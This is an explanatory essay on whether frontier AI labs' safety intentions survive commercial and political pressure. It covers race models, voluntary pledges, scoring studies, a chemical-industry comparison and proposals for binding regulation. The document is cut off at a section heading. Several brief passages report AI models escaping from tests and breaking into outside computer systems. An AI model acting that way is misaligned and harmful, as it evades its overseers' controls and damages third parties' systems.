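# Can AI companies' good intentions change outcomes under commercial and political pressure?

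## The two positions and how competition bears on them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose main AI research arm is Google DeepMind. SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI), Meta and several Chinese companies also train very large models. Lab leaders often say AI could end in catastrophe. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). They also say they intend to build it safely. But their companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and government goodwill, and safety work takes time and money that a competitor can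 spend on developing models faster. Critics and defenders of the labs disagree about whether good intentions can change much under those conditions.

### What the labs depend on

Google and Meta fund AI largely from their older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise the money. Investors had put $1.45 billion into Anthropic when Vox profiled it in July 2023. By the end of June 2026 the total was $141.1 billion, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. The prospectus also lists about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, almost all for computing, against revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that quarter's rate, so the plan only works if sales keep growing fast. Some of Anthropic's suppliers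 are also its rivals. It rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it warns that big cloud providers might favour their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Governments can put pressure on a lab because they buy its products, decide which countries may use them, influence whether its data centres get power and water, and write the rules. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of its newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports both episodes from the company's prospectus, which warns that such actions could happen again. The government restricted Anthropic's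 models in the same month that the company was reported to be helping it with offensive cyber operations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *why anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of ai*, news had come out earlier in June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working on these operations with the National Security Agency.

### The critique

A promise matters only when a company has a reason to break it. If a company pledges to test each model for a week before release, but would have done so anyway, the pledge has changed nothing. It starts to matter when the tests find a problem, a rival is about to launch, and another month of work would mean losing the market to that rival. But that is also when the company has the most reason to drop the pledge. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, so the company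 can easily rewrite it.

The argument that competition defeats good intentions applies even to lab leaders who are sincere. If they hold firm on safety, their company releases later, earns less, buys less computing power and loses researchers who want to work on the best models. Less scrupulous companies then gain influence over the technology. People in the field call it a race to the bottom when each company cuts safety because its rivals might. Showing that lab leaders are sincere therefore settles less than it seems to. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom he quotes, agrees that the staff are sincerely worried but thinks their worry makes matters worse, because a lab known for its worries makes it look acceptable for anybody to build the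 technology.

(A different complaint does concern motive. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to get rules that suit itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues along the same lines that heavy rules would be hardest on new companies. One can reject that charge entirely and still accept the argument about races.)

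*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria and documents unexplained revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer. Its evidence is limited to documents, so it cannot show whether a company with a thin policy nevertheless runs careful tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab lowers its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. It rates the labs' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions of governance, but that rating is a judgement, and the claim about the market is mostly a theory of why promises weaken.

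Companies' and analysts' statements to investors fit the critique fairly well. Anthropic's prospectus states that the company's success depends on its ability to keep developing the most advanced models, according to Financial Express. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises buyers of the stock to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of this structure. thezvi read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a few weeks later the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

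### The defence

Defenders answer that the critics treat the competitive disadvantage of being careful as fixed, when a careful company can reduce it for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice pushes others to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting market-like forces spread it. He explicitly says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

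This works partly by example. Once a lab has sold a competitive product with a safeguard, other labs can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable. Publishing safety methods also helps, since rivals can copy them without paying to invent them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow a written document of values and principles.

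Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Sometimes customers and the media have the same effect. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers are scarce enough to give it some force, but the account comes from Amodei, whose strategy it supports. thezvi, replying to the essay, worries that applicants may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

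A lab that builds the models can also influence policy by telling legislators what is technically feasible and backing laws that bind itself. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York, and in June 2026 it asked for compulsory outside testing and an agency able to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. A lab may also need to be at the frontier to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that the lack of frontier models to experiment on was badly holding up such research.

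All of this assumes that if the careful lab withdrew, a less careful firm would take its customers, staff and computing power. A lab should then be judged against its likely replacement, and by that standard even one that keeps half its promises might do some good. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as less total risk than there would be if the company did not exist.

Amodei concedes much to the other side. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and says that although a company pulls others upward more strongly when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi presses this point. A lab that races to the front to set an example of care also sets an example of speed, and rivals may copy the speed more closely. Amodei also notes that a company can still pull others upward from behind, though less strongly, which makes the case for leading weaker than the case for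 being present at all.

The two camps are also closer on law than their slogans suggest. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the race would make it harder and harder to work on the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes, and that "the only solution is legislation", which a critic could also have written. The camps still disagree about whether a well-meaning lab at the frontier makes such legislation, and careful conduct in the meantime, more likely.

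### Two labs, two choices

A small example helps show where the two sides disagree. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers in each cell show how much each lab gets of what it wants, mainly money and position, with Lab A's number first.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Lab A fast** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 8 from care and 10 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 3 from care and 5 from speed. Speed is better for A by 2 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 5 each, although both would prefer to be careful and get 8 each. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave the general form of this table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that responsible development could become a collective action problem, in which everyone would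 gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Now suppose the law imposes a penalty of 3 on a fast lab. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 7 by being fast and 8 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 2 by being fast and 3 by being careful. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the other lab does. But the penalty has to be dependable. If regulators catch only half of the offenders, a fast lab expects to lose 1.5, and being fast is again the better choice.

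Suppose instead that there is no law, but customers and recruits prefer careful labs, and that their preference is worth some amount *r*. Care pays 8 + *r* against 10, or 3 + *r* against 5. With *r* at 1, both labs still go fast. At exactly 2 they have no reason to choose either way, and only above 2 does care win. The dispute between critics and defenders is largely about the size of *r*. (The two remedies add up: a reward of 1 together with a sure penalty of 1.5 is enough, so a modest race to the top would reduce the amount of law needed.)

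Amodei thinks the reward for safety is large and that people underestimate it because it works out of sight. Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect a small one. Buyers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, so they can't pay more for a safer one, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard. They also compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States. The nuclear operators' scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions. The comparison covers only two industries, but it suggests that goodwill inside an industry does more when penalties back it up.

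Good intentions can change a lab's own conduct. If its leaders value care for its own sake at more than 2, the lab will be careful whatever its rival does. But the rival's payoffs stay the same, so the rival goes fast and gets 10, while the careful lab gets 3. If payoffs in one round buy computing power for the next, the careful lab shrinks, which illustrates the critique.

The prospects for caution improve if going fast against a careful rival is worth 7 instead of 10, because customers leave the one reckless lab. Each lab then does best by doing what the other does, and A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two in three. A believable promise from B has value even if nobody enforces it, because it raises A's estimate of that chance. The labs cannot simply sign a contract to be careful, because agreements between competitors about how fast to develop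 products raise antitrust problems, which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) discuss in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on which version people resemble. The study paired several hundred volunteers in a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half but carried a growing risk of a setback for that player alone. The researchers capped this risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent and expected people to respond to its size, but the planned comparison, between the 60 and 90 percent caps, showed no difference. An unplanned analysis found that players chose the unsafe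 option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. That looks more like the kinder table, where each side's behaviour depends on the other's. However, the game left out the feature of AI that worries people most, the risk of harm to bystanders.

### The race with many runners

The standard reference on races among more than two labs is still an Oxford University report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI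 works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* then looks for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone.

When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent; with five teams it is 80 percent. If every team knows every capability, the chances rise to 67 and 83 percent. Adding teams therefore raises the danger, and so does knowledge of other teams' progress, because the leader can see how close the second team is and reduces its safety level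 to stay ahead. The level it chooses equals its lead divided by *e*. Halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster with two uninformed teams from 50 percent to zero.

The results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety always reduces speed, that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that there are no customers, courts or regulators. No team can publish a safety method that the others adopt. A race to the top cannot occur in the model, so the model is not evidence against one.

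The race model helps clarify two of the defence's claims, one about the value of a lead and the other about replacement. When labs in the model have full information, a lead is what lets them take precautions, but leads in the real race are short. Amodei estimates that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As for replacement, a careful lab keeps a careless one out if the number of places at the frontier is fixed. But Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, which carried on without them, so their departure appears to have added a competitor. Whether that raised the danger depends on whether Anthropic did more to make the other labs careful or to make them hurry.

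Roussel and colleagues relax a different assumption. In their model, two states race to build superhuman AI, and losing control of it can harm them more than winning would benefit them. If both believe the harm would be great enough, stopping is in each state's own interest. If they expect less harm, sometimes the leader would rather stop but the runner-up races to catch up. A lab could therefore affect the outcome by persuading others of the danger, even without changing its own speed.

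### Four outcomes, four questions

People who argue about whether good intentions work often have different results in mind. Intentions might change the firm's own conduct, such as whether it delays a release or turns down a contract. They might change what rivals do, or what the law requires of everyone. Or they might change the total risk from AI, which is what most of the people involved say they care about. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A lab can keep every promise without any rival copying it, or rivals can copy a practice that makes little difference to safety. A lab can also behave better than any rival and still raise the total risk, if it adds more risk by speeding up the field than it removes by being careful. The firm's conduct and the text of a law are fairly easy to observe, but nobody can measure the total risk directly, so claims about it rely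 on models like the ones above.

The same four questions apply to all the cases between 2018 and December 2026. What did the people involved intend, as far as we can tell from what they said and did before they were tested? What pressure were they under, and what would they have lost by resisting it? What happened? What would probably have happened otherwise? Most disagreements end up being about the last question, the counterfactual. For example, people disagree about whether one employee's departure matters when the lab can hire someone else. The counterfactual is easy to get wrong even when the sequence of events seems clear.

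In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's and check its safety practice. OpenAI made the same commitment less than a month later, as Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes. OpenAI may already have been close to making this commitment, even though the timing looks like a race to the top. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, had quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 6 September as saying that no lab had solved the safety problem well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. The promise also required little of either company when they made it. By December, thezvi was reporting that neither gave its evaluators quite the access that "employee" implies, partly because both had trade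 secrets to protect.

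## Safety pledges made to governments, 2023 to 2026

A promise that requires little of a company when it signs can still matter later if somebody checks on it and the company loses something by breaking it. The big AI companies have made three sets of safety promises to governments: eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. All three are voluntary, and none includes a penalty for breaking it.

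### The White House and Seoul promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to guard their model weights (the learned numbers a thief could copy to run the model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

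The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with less advanced models could sign without the promises covering any of them. The September version set the threshold at each company's own best model instead. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did after signing.

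AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, including Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral from France. They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks, and keep below those thresholds. According to the UK government, they also committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The White House had not asked for this commitment. Before the next summit in February 2025, each company had to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

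When that deadline came, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Four more companies had joined by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts twelve companies with published policies. Several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, so those policies were not a result of it. The summit probably had more influence on companies that published later, such as Meta.

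### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the risks named in the commitment. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, such as the one to work on "protecting children".

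Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (A results table in another version of the paper gives this average as 23 percent and shows full marks for Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros.) The average was also low, at 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

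Some of the points were easy to earn. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. The highest average score, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of the companies don't make models that produce either, and they got those points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action. The company may still have acted, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies have the strongest reason to stay silent about security, where too much detail could help a thief, but at least one company earned each of the security points, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did. A point also doesn't show that a company did the work well. Meta got its point on child protection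 for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suspect that the commitments already suited the earlier group's business better. If they are right, the scores largely reflect what the companies would have done without a pledge.

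In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Google and Microsoft had promised to work towards sharing information with governments almost three years earlier. But in April, just a month before the agreements, Anthropic had restricted the release of a model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington. That alarm seems to explain the new agreements better than the earlier pledge does.

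### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses whether what companies do is good enough, whereas Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had documented what they promised. The institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grades in two of the six areas, and whether it signed at Seoul.

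| Company | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
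| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

The companies at the top of the index all signed the Seoul commitments, but among the rest, signing was a poor guide to performance. Alibaba, which did not sign, did better overall than xAI and Mistral, which did. The easiest part of the commitments for an outsider to check was whether a company had published a safety framework. Two years after Seoul, Z.ai had still not published one, and the index still recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

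The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed its pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Over the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, these companies and xAI published fuller frameworks. Legal pressure seems to have improved the frameworks even as competition weakened one of their main promises.

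The grades are opinions, and the reviewers who gave them are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its fears. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights publicly, because their customers add the safety controls. The four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the bottom four in the table, so some of their low marks may reflect missing information. The order at the top is easier to trust, because Wang and colleagues also found OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead, using a different method and a less demanding test.

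### What happened in the chemical industry

Neither study compares companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that didn't, which would help show whether signing does any good. Researchers have made that comparison for chemical companies. American chemical manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the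 codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each year, they scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level they estimated for a plant of its size and line of business. They then averaged these scores for each company and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

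Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period, which gave the test little variation to use. They are cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme, possibly because the programme drew attention to them.

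King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. When all companies sign the same code, they look alike to outsiders, so a dirty company can benefit from the clean ones' reputation. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because a company can argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox suggest that a programme needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect members and penalise them.

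The AI pledges share several weaknesses with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They mostly describe activities rather than results, rely on companies to report on themselves, and carry no penalties. But only six companies signed the 2026 accord, whereas Responsible Care had 160 members by 1996, and small groups usually find it easier to cooperate because each member has more to lose if the effort fails. AI pledges are harder to evaluate, however. King and Lenox could only do their study because the law made chemical plants publish their emissions, and no equivalent figure exists for the danger of an AI model. It is unclear whether the worst AI companies are the most eager to sign, as the dirtier chemical companies were, since the early signatories of 2023 scored comparatively well.

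The nuclear operators' scheme had advantages besides the regulator backing it. King and Lenox note that it involved few companies and that regulation had reduced competition between them. The AI industry also has few leading companies, but they compete hard and no comparable regulator backs their promises.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry, after some resistance, responded to the study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members to Responsible Care. Later research found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. King is describing the influence of his own work, though he says a federal report also credited the study.

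### The accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House was under pressure to act on AI safety. Models had escaped from tests and broken into outside computer systems, and elections were coming in November. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. But President Trump did not want new rules. His executive order in June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The details of this voluntary review were confidential, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the president asking him to publish them.

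Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Both companies had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that the accord asks each company to set up:

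1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
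4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose an auditor discovers a month before a launch that the monitoring misses some hacking attempts. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which has to make sure the company fixes it. Nothing in the four layers requires the company to delay the launch until the problem is fixed, or to tell the government or the public. Business Standard adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

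Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", though it has no legal force. Those words could mean very little, though a company might hesitate to embarrass a president who had put his name next to its own, because the government had restricted Anthropic's models only months earlier. Trump seems unlikely to use that power to enforce caution, since he wants American companies to move fast and praised what he called "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

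Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to work with independent evaluators, so the accord added little to their commitments on that point. It could matter more for xAI, where the July index had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If xAI now builds one and hires a serious auditor, the accord will probably be part of the reason.

On 3 December the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. It also said that minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have had a board committee meet to review their compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

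Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is more precise than the 2023 text because it includes dates and named bodies. It is also aimed more narrowly, at companies that train and deploy frontier models, although Nvidia is best known for its chips. It falls short on public verification, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found. Unlike Responsible Care, which introduced outside verification together with a way to discipline members, the accord has only the verification.

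### What could make a pledge bind

Consumer law can already turn some promises into obligations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, it may have broken the law even though it was never required to hire one. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain how the ban on unfair and deceptive acts applies to AI models, according to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*. The same order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, so companies may not expect the current administration to pursue broken safety promises hard.

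This kind of enforcement suits specific claims about the present. Proving that a company had failed to "advance AI safety research" would be difficult. Acting against a company that openly withdraws a promise would also be difficult, because the company is then telling customers the truth about its new policy. And if only precise promises can get companies into trouble, their lawyers will prefer vague ones.

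State governments can bring similar cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The court had not ruled on that request by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the court granted it, a complaint about what OpenAI told its customers would lead to outside oversight of how it builds its models, much more than most consumer cases achieve.

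On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They asked for an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health, interfere with other people's computer systems, and have forced the nonprofits to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. They cite incidents in which models attacked outside systems, as well as the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

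The plaintiffs deny that the industry has a right to regulate itself, so their suit does not depend on any company having broken a pledge. If they won, a court order would replace the pledges instead of enforcing them. Using the companies' warnings as evidence gives executives a reason to say less about the dangers they see. Courts may be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research over harm that has mostly not happened yet. The incidents that have happened give the plaintiffs a stronger case, but they might support a narrower order, such as one about how companies isolate models during tests.

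Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a permanent body with legal powers, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms pay for FINRA and must join it to trade securities. FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects its more than 3,000 member firms, and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Small rule changes can take effect at once, and the public and the commission then have 60 days to object.

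For AI, Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an industry body. He would build the body from the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members already included every major American lab except xAI when he wrote. In his example, a company whose model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the company released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and the supervising agency could sue if the body failed to act.

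A statutory body with compulsory membership could supply the reliable penalty needed in the two-lab example. A careful company wouldn't lose ground to a rival that stayed outside, at least among companies subject to American law. Because the body would be set up by statute, it could also let competitors agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

Thomas admits that the body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence, which raises the risk of regulatory capture. To guard against this, he wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that training a frontier model already costs so much that safety rules would do little more to keep newcomers out. FINRA's record is mixed, since Bernie Madoff ran his fraud under its supervision, though Thomas thinks a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch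 than thousands of brokers. His plan also needs Congress to pass a law, and voluntary pledges have so far helped the industry avoid legislation.

### Pledges as a first step

Shortly after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies could break such promises without serious consequences, and that campaigners should put most of their energy into binding law. A reader with experience of voluntary schemes in other industries agreed that law would be stronger but objected to the tone, arguing that companies will be harder to persuade to make another promise if critics tell them the last one meant nothing.

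The reader also thought that the newsletter had underestimated how much breaking a promise harms a company. The company looks untrustworthy to its staff, regulators and the public, and may face claims that it misled customers or, if its shares trade publicly, investors. Large organisations also find it easier to create teams and procedures than to remove them, so a pledge can leave a safety team in place after the people who signed it have lost interest. In many industries, voluntary rules have later become law.

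Four of the leading companies weakened their promises to pause despite these consequences, which are real but probably better at holding companies to promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a report or employing a team. Criticism could plausibly discourage companies, but the history of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, suggests that it can help when it is specific. According to King, the industry added inspections and discipline after researchers had shown that the program's members were doing no better than other companies.

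Pledges might also lead to law more slowly than their defenders hope. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. Three years later, the companies and the president agreed only that "over time, it may make sense" to write the accord's steps into law.

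## Legal structures meant to protect a mission: OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

A company that signs a pledge keeps the same executives, who answer to the same investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried a stronger method, changing who controls the company. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive and can dismiss them. If the directors refuse to sell a profitable product that shareholders want on the market, the shareholders can eventually replace them. Both labs gave the power to choose most or all directors to people outside the ordinary shareholder vote, so that someone could put safety first even when it cost investors money.

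In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) know of only three companies that took investors' money, let people the investors had not chosen overrule them, and had a mission likely to conflict sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its charter

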